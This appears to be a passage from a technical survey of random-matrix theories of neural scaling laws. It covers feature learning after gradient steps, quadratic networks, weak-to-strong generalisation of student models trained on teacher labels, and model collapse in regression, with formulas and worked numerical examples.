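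The weights in the sum are the same for every direction. The current value of v_i has full weight, as it would if the sample were perfectly representative, and corrections from past values slow the learning. Over a long time, the weights add up to 1/(1 + δ), the factor by which a finite sample reduces the contribution of each example. The final v_i is then kappa β_i/(λ_i + kappa), as in ridge regression. The equation shows how the effective ridge builds up during training. In simulations, the directions with large eigenvalues were learned first, and the average errors followed the theory.

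With noise in the training, the test error falls at first and later rises, because the average fit keeps improving but the random fluctuations around it grow. The best time to stop is when the fluctuations begin to add error faster than the improving fit removes it. Kramp and colleagues derived how this time depends on the exponent of the eigenvalues and the strength of the weight decay. Their model has the same features as the target, so it does not describe the effect of width, whereas the model of Paquette and colleagues does.

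### Which exponents match real networks

The theory has been most accurate for models with fixed features. Wei and colleagues, for example, predicted rates for ResNet kernels that were close to the measured ones. Vyas and colleagues showed that trained networks do not follow the exponents of their initial kernels, so a spectrum measured before training is not enough to predict how a network will scale.

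With independent Gaussian weights, the theory predicts that the error approaches its infinite-width value as 1/n1 as the width n1 grows. But Atanasov and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that learn features had other exponents. They can reproduce such exponents by giving the random weights a covariance with power-law eigenvalues. For example, if those eigenvalues fall as i^(−0.75), the excess error falls only as n1^(−1/3). However, they say it is unclear whether this explains the experiments, because correlations between the layers of a trained network could have the same effect.

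For language models, the theory can produce an exponent below 0.1 by assuming a small enough t, but this is a fit, because nobody has derived that value of t from text data. Maloney and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of embedded text, but the exponent also depends on how the target is spread over the eigenvectors. They suggest that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, but caution that their conclusions may not apply to models that learn representations.

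In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) claim to explain scaling laws rigorously, including those of Transformers. Their exponent is the standard one for ridge regression with noisy labels. For Transformers, they assume that the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law, which is the main thing an explanation would have to establish. They also state a decay of i^(−1/β) with β above 1, but their formula for the exponent requires i^(−β).

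Even an exact match would not identify the cause. If a model's error falls as m^(−1/2), the target could have t = 0.5 and no label noise, or t = 1 and noisy labels, with a well-chosen ridge. Alternatively, the eigenvalues could have a = 1.5 and the target a large t, with the random features contributing most of the error. Theories other than random-matrix theory also predict power laws. For instance, Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan derived an exponent of about 4/d for data on a surface of dimension d.

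Experiments can distinguish some of these causes. In the three random-feature examples, averaging several models would greatly reduce the error only in the third, and removing the label noise would steepen the curve only in the second.

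## From 2022: deeper networks and trained first layers

Every exact formula so far describes a model whose features stay fixed while it fits the labels. Practical networks change their features during training, and Vyas and colleagues found that the errors of such networks fall faster with more data than those of the networks' initial kernels. This is the main objection to the theory. Since 2022, researchers have partly answered it, first by analysing models with more layers and more realistic weights, then by analysing models whose first layer is also trained.

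### Depth with frozen weights

To make the random feature model deeper, one feeds the features of each layer into another random layer and still fits only the output weights. Gaussian equivalence then applies one layer at a time. Each layer acts as a linear map plus independent noise, so the next layer receives the old noise along with the signal and adds noise of its own:

covariance of layer l = zeta_l W_l (covariance of layer l − 1) W_lᵀ + (noise variance of layer l) I

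Here W_l is the layer's weight matrix, scaled so that each unit's weight vector has length about one, and zeta_l is the square of the activation's average slope on that layer's inputs.

In the proportional limit, a deeper random network still learns only the linear part of its target, because a chain of linear maps is linear, and the extra layers only add noise. With a centred ReLU, the linear part accounts for 73% of a feature's variance after one layer, 54% after two and 39% after three. If every layer is very wide, the model is linear regression on the raw inputs with a built-in ridge of 0.36 for one layer, 0.86 for two and 1.53 for three. The extra layers help only if the labels are noisy enough to need such a large ridge, and increasing gamma would have the same effect.

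### Weights with structure

Trained weights are not independent Gaussians. Florentin Guth and colleagues found that, for some tasks, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones of the same covariance gives comparable accuracy. This suggests studying deep networks with random but structured weights. Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) studied such networks in two steps in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*.

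They first proved an error formula for ridge regression on a broad class of fixed features, including any features of Gaussian inputs that cannot change abruptly as the input changes. The formula depends on the covariance of the model's features, the covariance of the features that generate the labels, and the covariance between the two sets. Its effective ridge solves the usual equation. At a fixed positive ridge, the formula differs from the actual error by at most order 1/√m, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of m.

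They then calculated these covariances with the layer-by-layer recursion. A layer's weight vectors may have any covariance, including one that depends on the weights of earlier layers, as long as the vectors of different units are nearly orthogonal. Schröder and colleagues proved the recursion for two layers and conjectured it for more. In one test, the first two of three hidden layers had the same weights, and the covariance of the third layer's weights depended on the first layer. The predicted errors still matched simulations with n0 = 1,000.

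The recursion needs only the weight matrices, so one can also apply it to a trained network, although the proof does not cover this case. Schröder and colleagues trained a ReLU network with the Adam optimiser on 1,400 Gaussian inputs that had the mean and covariance of handwritten digits, then refitted its output weights by ridge regression on new data. The formula predicted the learning curve well. After enough training, the network also beat ridge regression on the raw inputs at every sample size tested, although its features were still effectively linear.

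A linear model can gain this much because training changes which directions the ridge penalises. Suppose there are 100 isotropic input directions and 50 noise-free examples, and the target depends on only one direction. Ridgeless regression on the raw inputs has an error of 0.5. If the features magnify the relevant direction tenfold, its eigenvalue becomes 100, and the error formula for structured data gives an error of 0.0002.

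The predictions also agreed well with the measured errors on real digit data labelled odd or even, but Schröder and colleagues had to estimate the feature covariances from the data. Their theory takes the trained weights as given and does not explain how training finds them.

### Random and learned features in linear networks

A network without nonlinear activations can only compute a linear function of its input, but training it still changes its hidden features. In *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022) used such networks to compare random and learned features at the same width. They start from Gaussian weights, keep only the settings that fit the training data exactly, and measure the average error of the networks that remain. In the random version, the hidden weights stay as first drawn and only the output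 weights adapt to the data.

Take one hidden layer, isotropic inputs, a linear target with |b| = 1 and fewer examples than input dimensions. Let A = 1 − m/n0, the error of the noise-free minimum-norm fit, and let v be the variance of the network's outputs before it sees any data. For n1 above m, the random version has an error of

A + s m/(n0 − m) + vA(1 − m/n1) + (A + s) m/(n1 − m)

The third term is the scatter among the networks that fit the data, and the last is the familiar excess error from finite width. If all the weights adapt, a single number z replaces the last two terms. It is the positive solution of

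z² = vA [(1 − m/n1) z + (m/n1)(A + s)]

which stays finite at every width. For m = n0/2, v = 1/4 and no label noise, the formulas give:

| n1/m | random hidden layer | trained hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 5.51 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| infinite | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first entry for the random layer comes from the separate formula for widths below m. The random layer has the usual peak near n1 = m, but the trained layer has none because its weights can align with the target. Label noise still produces a peak at m = n0 for both layers.

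At large widths, the errors of the two versions have the same first correction to the infinite-width value, proportional to m/n1, and differ only at order (m/n1)². A theory that keeps only the first correction therefore cannot show whether learning the features helped.

If v exceeds 1 + s/A, the trained network does better the narrower it is, while the random version does best at an intermediate width. These results come from the replica method and agree with simulations. They describe solutions drawn at random from all those that fit the training data exactly, which may not resemble the solution that gradient descent finds.

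### One gradient step is nearly rank one

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse because their trained weights depend on the data in a complicated way. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, made the problem tractable by training the first layer for a single step. They then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on a second training set, so the new features were independent of the data used in the fit.

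Let w_j be the weight vector of hidden unit j, with length about one, and a_j its initial output weight, of order 1/√n1. With this scaling the network's initial output is close to zero. A gradient step with learning rate r changes w_j by

r a_j × the average of y σ′(w_j·x) x over the training examples

The slope σ′ varies from one unit to another, but its average √zeta is the same for all of them. Replacing the slope by its average gives

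change in w_j ≈ r √zeta a_j h, where h = the average of y x

Every unit moves along the same vector h, by an amount proportional to its own output weight, so the change in the whole weight matrix is close to rank one. The remainder is spread over many directions, and Ba and colleagues proved that its largest singular value is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about √m, up to logarithms.

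For isotropic inputs, h is a crude estimate of b, the linear part of the target. With enough examples it converges to b. With m proportional to n0, each of its n0 coordinates has a sampling error, and the squared cosine of the angle between h and b is

C = |b|² / (|b|² + phi × the variance of the labels)

If the labels have variance 1, half of it from the linear part, and there are four examples per input dimension, then C = 2/3.

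The singular values of the initial weight matrix follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, with an upper edge at 1 + √(n1/n0). Adding a rank-one matrix can push one singular value above this edge without moving the rest of the spectrum. This outlier appears once the strength of the addition, theta = r √zeta |h|, exceeds (n1/n0)^(1/4). Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge and its singular vector carries no information about b. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché found the same kind of transition in sample covariance matrices in 2005.

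When n1 = n0, the edge is at 2 and the threshold is at 1. With theta = 2 (a learning rate of about 4.6 for the ReLU in the example above), the outlier is at 2.5. The squared cosine between its singular vector and b is only 0.5 because the random weights perturb the direction that h supplied.

### Why a small step stays linear

If r stays fixed as the network grows, the step changes the weight matrix by an amount comparable to its largest singular value but hardly changes any individual unit. With n0 = n1 = 10,000, the step moves each w_j by around 0.01. The inner products between different units, typically about 0.01 before the step, change by around 0.0001. The derivation of Gaussian equivalence requires only that the units be nearly orthogonal, so it still works as long as the linear part uses the new weights.

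The model therefore remains a linear model with noise, and its error cannot fall below q, the variance of the target's nonlinear part. Ba and colleagues proved that the step still lowers the error for any proportions of m, n0 and n1, provided the activation and the target both have a linear part. The features now vary more along h, much as in the example with one magnified direction. The gain vanishes as n1/n0 grows, because the random weights of a very wide network contribute a large multiple of the identity to the kernel, which makes the step's rank-one addition of fixed size negligible.

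Ba and colleagues' proofs assume an odd activation function and a target that depends on one direction of the input, y = g(b·x) plus noise. The equivalence holds for any fixed number of small steps. The predicted errors matched simulations of a ReLU network over 50 steps, but in other runs the equivalence failed when the first layer was trained for longer.

### Larger steps and nonlinear functions

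Now let r grow like √n1, so that each w_j changes by an amount comparable to its own length. Write t for the projection of x on h, scaled to variance one. The input to unit j becomes

z_j + c_j t

where z_j is the old random input and c_j is proportional to a_j. All units now share the variable t, and their weight vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal. Gaussian equivalence breaks down.

This failure makes nonlinear learning possible. The average feature over units with the same c is E σ(z + ct), a nonlinear function of t, and the output layer can combine these functions across values of c. For σ = erf, the average is erf(ct/√3). A target equal to erf(t), which depends on only one direction, is then easy to learn because units with c near √3 average to approximately erf(t).

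Ba and colleagues proved that in this example the error after one large step is at most of order n0/m, so it approaches zero when there are many examples per dimension. In the proportional limit, neither the random features nor the network's initial NTK can have an error below 0.040, the variance of the nonlinear part of the target (about 9% of the total variance). This upper bound shows an advantage only for certain pairs of activation and target. For other pairs, they expect that learning good features takes more than one step.

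Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, found exact errors for steps of intermediate size. Let r grow like m^e with e between 0 and 1/2. Expanding σ(z_j + c_j t) in powers of t adds a series of rank-one matrices to the original features, one for each power. Relative to the largest singular value of the original features, the matrix for t^k has a size of order

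m^(ke − (k − 1)/2)

The degree-k term appears once e exceeds (k − 1)/(2k), so the linear term appears first, followed by the quadratic term at e = 1/4, the cubic at e = 1/3 and the quartic at e = 3/8. The error drops by a fixed amount at each of these values and stays flat in between.

Moniri and colleagues proved that replacing the trained features with the original features plus these few extra matrices leaves the limiting error unchanged. The error can then be calculated by applying Gaussian equivalence to the original features alone. For a given ridge, activation and set of proportions, the gain from the linear term is proportional to |b|² C, and the further gain from the quadratic term is proportional to C² times the variance of the target's quadratic part. C is squared in the second gain because t² tracks the square of the true projection less accurately than t tracks the projection.

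In simulations with m = 1,000, n1 = 500 and n0 = 300, Moniri and colleagues compared a linear target with label noise to a noise-free target in which a quadratic part replaced the noise. The two test errors fell together as e increased to about 1/4. They separated at larger e because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn. The regimes are close together at this size, since m^(1/4) is 5.6 and m^(1/3) is 10.

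If the target has no linear part, C is zero and the step brings no improvement in this limit. For example, with the quadratic target x₁² − 1, y x averages to zero and h points in a random direction. Learning such targets takes more than a fixed number of examples per dimension.

### The spiked random feature model

The number of extra matrices grows without bound as e approaches 1/2, so Moniri and colleagues' method does not cover the largest step. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, treated that case with the replica method. They replaced the trained network with a spiked random feature model, whose first layer is a random matrix plus a rank-one term, the spike. Their formula closely matched the original network's learning curves.

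Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, proved the result and showed when it applies. If the gradient step uses at least n0^(1 + ε) examples for some positive ε, the spike points exactly along the target and the rest of the update is negligible. With only a fixed multiple of n0 examples, the remaining weights acquire some structure, so treating them as isotropic is only an approximation.

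Their deterministic equivalent handles the shared variable t by fixing it first. For a given t, the features of a unit are

E σ(z + ct) + a linear function of the other input directions + noise

so Gaussian equivalence holds again, but with a slope and a noise level that depend on t. The factor 1/(1 + δ) that discounts each training example now depends on t as well, and the equations average over t. This breaks the usual derivation of generalised cross-validation.

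Dandi and colleagues keep the number of equations finite by letting the initial output weights take only a few distinct values. Units with the same value form a group and have the same c, so the unknowns are a few numbers for each group and each pair of groups. The test error is then an average over a single Gaussian variable t.

The number of distinct values turns out to matter for learning. With erf units and one value, the average feature is a single S-shaped function of t, and the output layer can only rescale it. With two values, it can combine two such curves into a function that rises, falls and rises again. In simulations with ReLU units, a tanh target, 2,048 hidden units and one, two or four values, the error dropped markedly once there was more than one value, and the theoretical curves agreed with the measurements. (The theorem itself assumes an odd activation, so the ReLU lies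 outside it.)

The same equations give the spectrum of the trained features. In an example with ReLU units and a sine target, training widened the main part of the spectrum and lengthened its tail. Earlier experiments had linked such heavy tails to good generalisation in networks trained for many steps. The theory covers only one training step, with Gaussian inputs and a target that has a single relevant direction.

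### Kernels that adapt to the labels

One can also train the network to the end, rather than for one step, and simplify the analysis by making the network infinitely wide. In the NTK limit, the features stay fixed during training. But if one divides the output by an extra factor of √n1 and raises the learning rate to match, the features move by an amount that does not depend on the width. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that the final predictions of such networks still follow a kernel formula, with a kernel that depends on the training labels.

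Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of all the weights, is what makes this possible. With an activation such as the ReLU, multiplying all the weights of a network with D layers of weights by a constant multiplies its output by the D-th power of that constant. It follows that D times the output equals the inner product of the weights with the output's gradient. When training under weight decay comes to rest, the weights are themselves a sum of the gradients at the training inputs, each multiplied by the error that remains there. Together these give

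output at x = a constant × the sum over training examples of (remaining error) × K(x, x′)

where K is the NTK at the end of training. Without weight decay, the final function generally depends on the whole history of the kernel. Lauditi and colleagues illustrated both cases with a network of width 5,000 trained on 300 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10. Its predictions matched the final kernel's only when weight decay was present.

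They also analysed training with added noise, which in the long run samples the weights from a Bayesian posterior. The kernel is then the solution to an optimisation problem with two competing terms. One is lower when the labels lie along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, and the other grows as the features move away from their initial distribution. A parameter for the strength of feature learning sets the balance, and setting it to zero recovers the frozen kernel. In this much simpler setting, training therefore produces the alignment that Wei and colleagues measured in pretrained networks.

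On the benchmark data Lauditi and colleagues tried, the adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the frozen ones. The theory is exact when the width goes to infinity with the number of examples fixed, but it does not give the test error as a function of m, n0 and n1. One has to solve for the m × m kernel matrices numerically for each training set, in general with random sampling. Deep linear networks are an exception, since one can solve their equations layer by layer.

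### Quadratic networks

One nonlinear network permits an analysis of full training at finite width. Its activation is z², centred, and its output weights are fixed and equal. The output depends on the first-layer weights only through the matrix

S = W1ᵀW1, up to scaling

and it is linear in S. Training the network is therefore a regression problem whose unknown is a matrix. S cannot have negative eigenvalues and its rank is at most n1, while weight decay on W1 becomes a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of S, which favours low rank.

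Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, derived equations for training a quadratic network by gradient descent with very small steps, using labels from a second quadratic network. With label noise, they found that the error falls again beyond interpolation (double descent), even though the network learns its features. In the limit of weak weight decay, they also obtained an exact threshold for recovering the target perfectly, as a function of the two networks' widths.

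Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied the weights with the lowest training loss for a quadratic target whose matrix has eigenvalues proportional to i^(−g), with g above 1/2. The learned matrix behaves as if one had taken the target's matrix, added a random symmetric matrix of strength delta, subtracted a constant from every eigenvalue and kept at most the n1 largest positive ones. Two equations determine delta and the constant. The error against noise-free labels is

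4 m delta²/n0² − s

With noisy labels, weak weight decay and a sample size well above n0 but below n0², the error goes through several stages as the network widens. Up to constant factors, these are:

- n1^(−(2g − 1)) in a narrow network, from target directions that it has no units for
- n0 n1/m, from noise, once the width exceeds about (m/n0)^(1/(2g))
- m/(n0 n1) beyond interpolation, which happens near n1 = m/n0
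- a plateau at large widths

The peak therefore occurs where the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples, as the first peak did in Adlam and Pennington's simulations of the NTK.

For n0 = 400, m = 40,000 and g = 1.25, the best width is of order 6 and the peak is near 100. The error is of order 0.06 at the best width and 0.6 on the plateau. These figures leave out constants, which may be large at such sizes. A well-chosen weight decay removes the rise and keeps the error at the lower value for any larger width. Training a wide network and then discarding all but the largest eigenvalues of S does the same. Choosing the best width, tuning weight decay and discarding eigenvalues all reach the best rate that any method could achieve.

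A frozen kernel would do far worse on this target. With isotropic inputs, it learns little of any of the 80,199 quadratic functions of 400 inputs until it has a comparable number of examples. The quadratic network starts to learn once m is well above 400, because it can concentrate on the target's few strong directions.

Direct numerical minimisation with n0 = 400 agreed closely with the predictions, even for a network with a single hidden unit. But the equations have not been proved, and they extend a calculation for m of order n0² to other sample sizes. Existing methods of proof do not apply below n1 = n0, where the limit on the rank makes the problem non-convex. In the regime that both papers cover, the equations coincide with the gradient-descent equations of Martin and colleagues.

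The set-up is favourable because the inputs are Gaussian and a wide enough network can represent the target exactly. Girardin and colleagues do not expect the exact exponents to carry over to realistic deep networks, but they expect a similar analysis to work for a single attention head, the component of a language model that compares pairs of tokens, because the head also depends on its weights through a product of two matrices.

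## From 2024: students trained on another model's labels

In the calculations so far, the training labels came from the target function, perhaps with added noise. Developers now often train models on labels that another model produced. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large language models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The larger model (the student) consistently outperformed its teacher, although the fine-tuning used none of the true labels. This is weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of its size, the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

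(student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap on language tasks even with very weak teachers, but usually only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

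It is odd that this happens at all, since the student would fit its training labels best by copying the teacher's mistakes.

### How a student can filter out its teacher's errors

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that the effect needs no pretraining. Their teacher is a random feature model of width n1 with unlimited true labels, so its width is its only handicap. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and learns from unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher, using gradient descent with very small steps. After training time T, its component along the i-th eigenfunction of the kernel is

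(1 − e^(−λ_i T)) × the teacher's component

The student therefore copies the directions with large eigenvalues first. If training never stops, it copies everything.

Suppose the target is a single eigenfunction with variance one, and the teacher's error is E. The teacher is the closest function to the target that its features can form, so its component along the target is exactly 1 − E. The shortfall of E contributes E² to the error, and spurious components along other eigenfunctions contribute the remaining E(1 − E). With E = 0.1, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.09. A student that copied only the teacher's component along the target would have an error of 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's.

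These parts are the bias and the variance V_P from the 2020 decomposition. Stopping the student's training early can remove much of V_P if the spurious signal lies mostly in directions with smaller eigenvalues than the target's.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived a deterministic equivalent for the student's error at any stopping time. Let kappa be the teacher's effective ridge, at which the sum of λ_i/(λ_i + kappa) equals n1, and let u_i = kappa/(λ_i + kappa). The teacher's error is the sum of λ_i β_i² u_i. The student's is

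the sum of λ_i β_i² [u_i + (1 − u_i) e^(−λ_i T)]² + S × the sum of λ_i β_i² u_i (1 − u_i)

The first sum is the part of the target that the student is missing. S is the share of the spurious signal that the student has copied, and it rises from 0 to 1 during training. Each direction's weight in S is proportional to λ_j/(λ_j + kappa)², which is largest at λ_j = kappa, the edge of what the teacher can represent.

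Take the earlier example of 100 strong directions with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. A teacher with 200 random features has a kappa of 0.091 and an error of 0.084 on a target in the strong directions. The formula gives these errors for its student:

| training time T | missing part of the target | copied spurious signal | student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.179 |
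| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| infinite | 0.007 | 0.077 | 0.084 |

Between T = 10 and T = 100, the student's error is less than a sixth of its teacher's. It cannot fall to 0.007, because about 7% of the spurious signal lies in the strong directions, where the student can't filter it out without also losing the target. If the target lies in the weak directions instead, the teacher's error is 0.989, and no stopping time brings the student's error below 0.978.

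### The quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues proved that for a target of variance one, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of its teacher's error. If the teacher's error is 0.9, for example, the student's can't be below about 0.61. The bound holds because early stopping and ridge penalties only shrink the components of the labels, which keeps the student's function inside a ball that has zero and the teacher's function at opposite ends of a diameter. The target lies outside this ball, at a distance that depends on the teacher's error. The bound still applies if the student has better, pretrained features, but not if its predictions already resemble the target before it sees any labels.

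Researchers took longer to establish how close a student can come to the limit. For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues showed that the student's error is at most roughly the teacher's error to the power 1.49, assuming without proof that Gaussian features can replace the real ones. For networks without a nonlinearity, they proved that the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's. Power laws fitted to their simulations had exponents of 1.85 and 2.03.

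Oliveira and Paquette obtained the exponent 2 for ReLU networks, with inputs on a sphere and a target of a single polynomial degree k. If n1 grows faster than n0^k, the teacher's error is of order n0^k/n1 and the best student's error is of order (n0^k/n1)^2. For a linear target (k = 1) with n0 = 100 and n1 = 10,000, these orders are 0.01 and 0.0001. If the student trains long enough to learn the degrees at the edge of the teacher's capacity, its error returns to the same order as the teacher's.

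A student may improve less on its teacher when the target mixes polynomial degrees. Suppose a quadratic target has a small degree-four part, with a share of the variance of order 1/n0. A teacher of width n0³ is too narrow to learn degree four, so its error is of order 1/n0, and the best student improves on it by only a constant factor. A teacher of width n0⁵ can learn both degrees. But if the degree-four share is of order n0^(−5), the exponent is 5/3 instead of 2, because by the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-four errors.

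These theorems describe the deterministic equivalent, which Oliveira and Paquette derived for Gaussian features. They assume that the ReLU network's actual errors approach it. Their simulations with a quadratic target, input dimensions of 8, 16 and 28, and teachers of width n0³ support the assumption.

### Changing the exponent with noisy teachers

In practice, a teacher model is trained on limited, noisy data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that each have a finite sample, a finite width and a ridge penalty. The teacher fits m noisy examples, then labels m′ fresh inputs for the student without adding further noise.

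For eigenvalues i^(−a) and target variances i^(−1−t), let L be the number of directions that the teacher learns and L′ the number that the student learns. The teacher's noise error is again about sL/m. When both networks are very wide and L′ is smaller than L, the student's error is, up to constant factors,

L′^(−min(t, 2a)) + (s L′/m)(1 + L/m′)

The student therefore inherits noise only in the directions it learns. For a very wide teacher with almost no ridge, L is about m and the teacher's error levels off at order s, as before. When a = 2 and t = 1, the error of a student of this teacher falls as 1/√m if the student has m′ = m and a ridge that limits it to about √m directions. This is the best possible rate from m noisy labels, and Wu and colleagues showed that no student improves the exponent of an optimally tuned teacher.

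This student outperforms its teacher because it is more regularised, so "strong" is a slightly misleading name. If the teacher labels unlimited inputs, the student must be narrower than the teacher to improve the exponent. The student can also outperform the teacher in a second way, closer to Medvedev and colleagues' setting, even with noise-free labels. In this case, the teacher's main error comes from distortion by its random features, the student must be wider, and t must exceed a.

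The formula for the student's error has a proven bound on its accuracy, under an assumption about how the features concentrate. But the bound does not shrink in proportion to the student's error, so it confirms the exponents only in some regimes. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a proportional bound holds. In simulations with 20,000 Gaussian features, a student reached the best rate while its teacher's error stayed flat, and no student improved on the exponent of a tuned teacher. The formula also tracked the errors on handwritten digits, once the researchers had estimated the eigenvalues and the target from a large data set.

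### Model collapse in regression

Training on another model's output can also do harm. Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on the output of earlier models. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, studied a chain of g linear models, each fitted by least squares to m0 examples that its predecessor labelled, with fresh noise of variance s0. A final model then fits m examples labelled by the last of them. With phi0 = n0/m0 below 1, its error against the original target is

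s phi/(1 − phi) + g s0 phi0/(1 − phi0)

Least squares adds an independent error at each generation, and the errors accumulate. In one simulation, n0 = 300, m0 = 600 and s0 = 0.04, so every generation adds 0.04 to the error. The final fit, with 1,000 examples and s = 0.01, adds only 0.004. More data for the final fit cannot remove the error from earlier generations.

If each generation has fewer examples than dimensions, the chain loses signal even without noise, because each minimum-norm fit keeps only the part of the previous generation's weights that lies in the span of the new generation's inputs. With phi0 = 2 and new inputs every time, each generation loses half of the remaining squared length, so about 97% is gone after five. If all generations share the same inputs, only the first loses signal.

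A ridge penalty limits the damage when the eigenvalues follow a power law. A final model that learns L′ directions inherits noise of about

(g s0 L′/m0)(1 + n0/m)

up to constants. Apart from the factor g, this is the noise term in Wu and colleagues' formula, with a least-squares teacher that learns all n0 directions. The best ridge is therefore larger than for true labels. With the ridge that would be best for true labels, L′ grows with the sample size, and the model copies more and more of the inherited noise. In simulations the error then rose with more data. Kernel regression on handwritten digits also stopped improving.

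### What separates gain from harm

Since the same formula covers both cases, their results differ partly because they use different baselines. Weak-to-strong experiments compare the student with its teacher, while studies of collapse compare it with a model trained on true labels. The same student can therefore outperform its teacher and still do worse than a model trained on true labels.

A student can filter out the teacher's errors in directions that are not needed for the target, if training stops early enough or the ridge penalty is large enough. It cannot remove errors in the directions that are needed, and each further generation adds more of them.

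Mixing in true labels does not fully solve this. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, considered a training set in which a fraction p of the labels comes from a wrong linear function, whose average squared gap from the target is c². For isotropic inputs and no ridge, with phi below 1, the error is

s phi/(1 − phi) + [p² + p(1 − p) phi/(1 − phi)] c²

With unlimited data, the fit converges to a weighted average of the two functions, which leaves an error floor of p²c². The paper stresses that even 1% of synthetic data can halt progress. This is true in the model, but at 1% the floor is only 0.0001 c². With n0 = 100 and s = c² = 1, the ordinary error from noise stays above this floor until m reaches about a million. The floor also depends on the synthetic labels never improving. Giving these labels less weight lowers the floor, but removes it only if their weight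 goes to zero.

Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted plateau in networks trained on handwritten digits. They also trained GPT-2 language models on mixtures of simple stories and imitations written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The imitations slowed the improvement with more data, but the authors only expected a plateau and did not observe one. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of a larger language model.)

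Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from differing definitions of "collapse". *Position* (2025) points out that in linear regression, the error diverges if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If the data accumulate instead, whether the model collapses depends on which published definition one uses. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies several models that train on each other's outputs. It shows for linear regression that a model's position in the network of which models train on which determines whether it collapses, if the models are of comparable quality.

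### How much this explains about language models

The random-feature results prove that a student can beat its teacher without prior knowledge, but they do not show that GPT-4 did so for the same reason. Burns and colleagues' students had learned a great deal from pretraining, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning what the student has already learned and the teacher has not. The random-feature student has no such knowledge. Burns and colleagues also used an extra training term, absent from the random-feature models, that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions.

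According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues also saw the effect when they kept the student's internal features fixed and fitted only a linear output. The formulas for fixed features could apply there, using the eigenvalues of the pretrained features. A direct test would measure whether the weak teacher's errors lie along the small-eigenvalue directions of those features, and whether longer training makes the student copy those errors.

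The quadratic limit does not apply directly to the language tasks either, because it concerns squared error and most of those tasks are classification. If a teacher's component along the target is only 0.1 and the student merely filters out the rest, the student's squared error is at least 0.81, but its predictions always have the right sign. Wu and Sahai proved that a student in a Gaussian classification model can succeed even when its teacher's labels are close to random guesses.

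Theory for students that learn their features is still at an early stage. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a linear convolutional teacher and a two-layer ReLU student, trained by gradient descent on synthetic data made of signals and noise.
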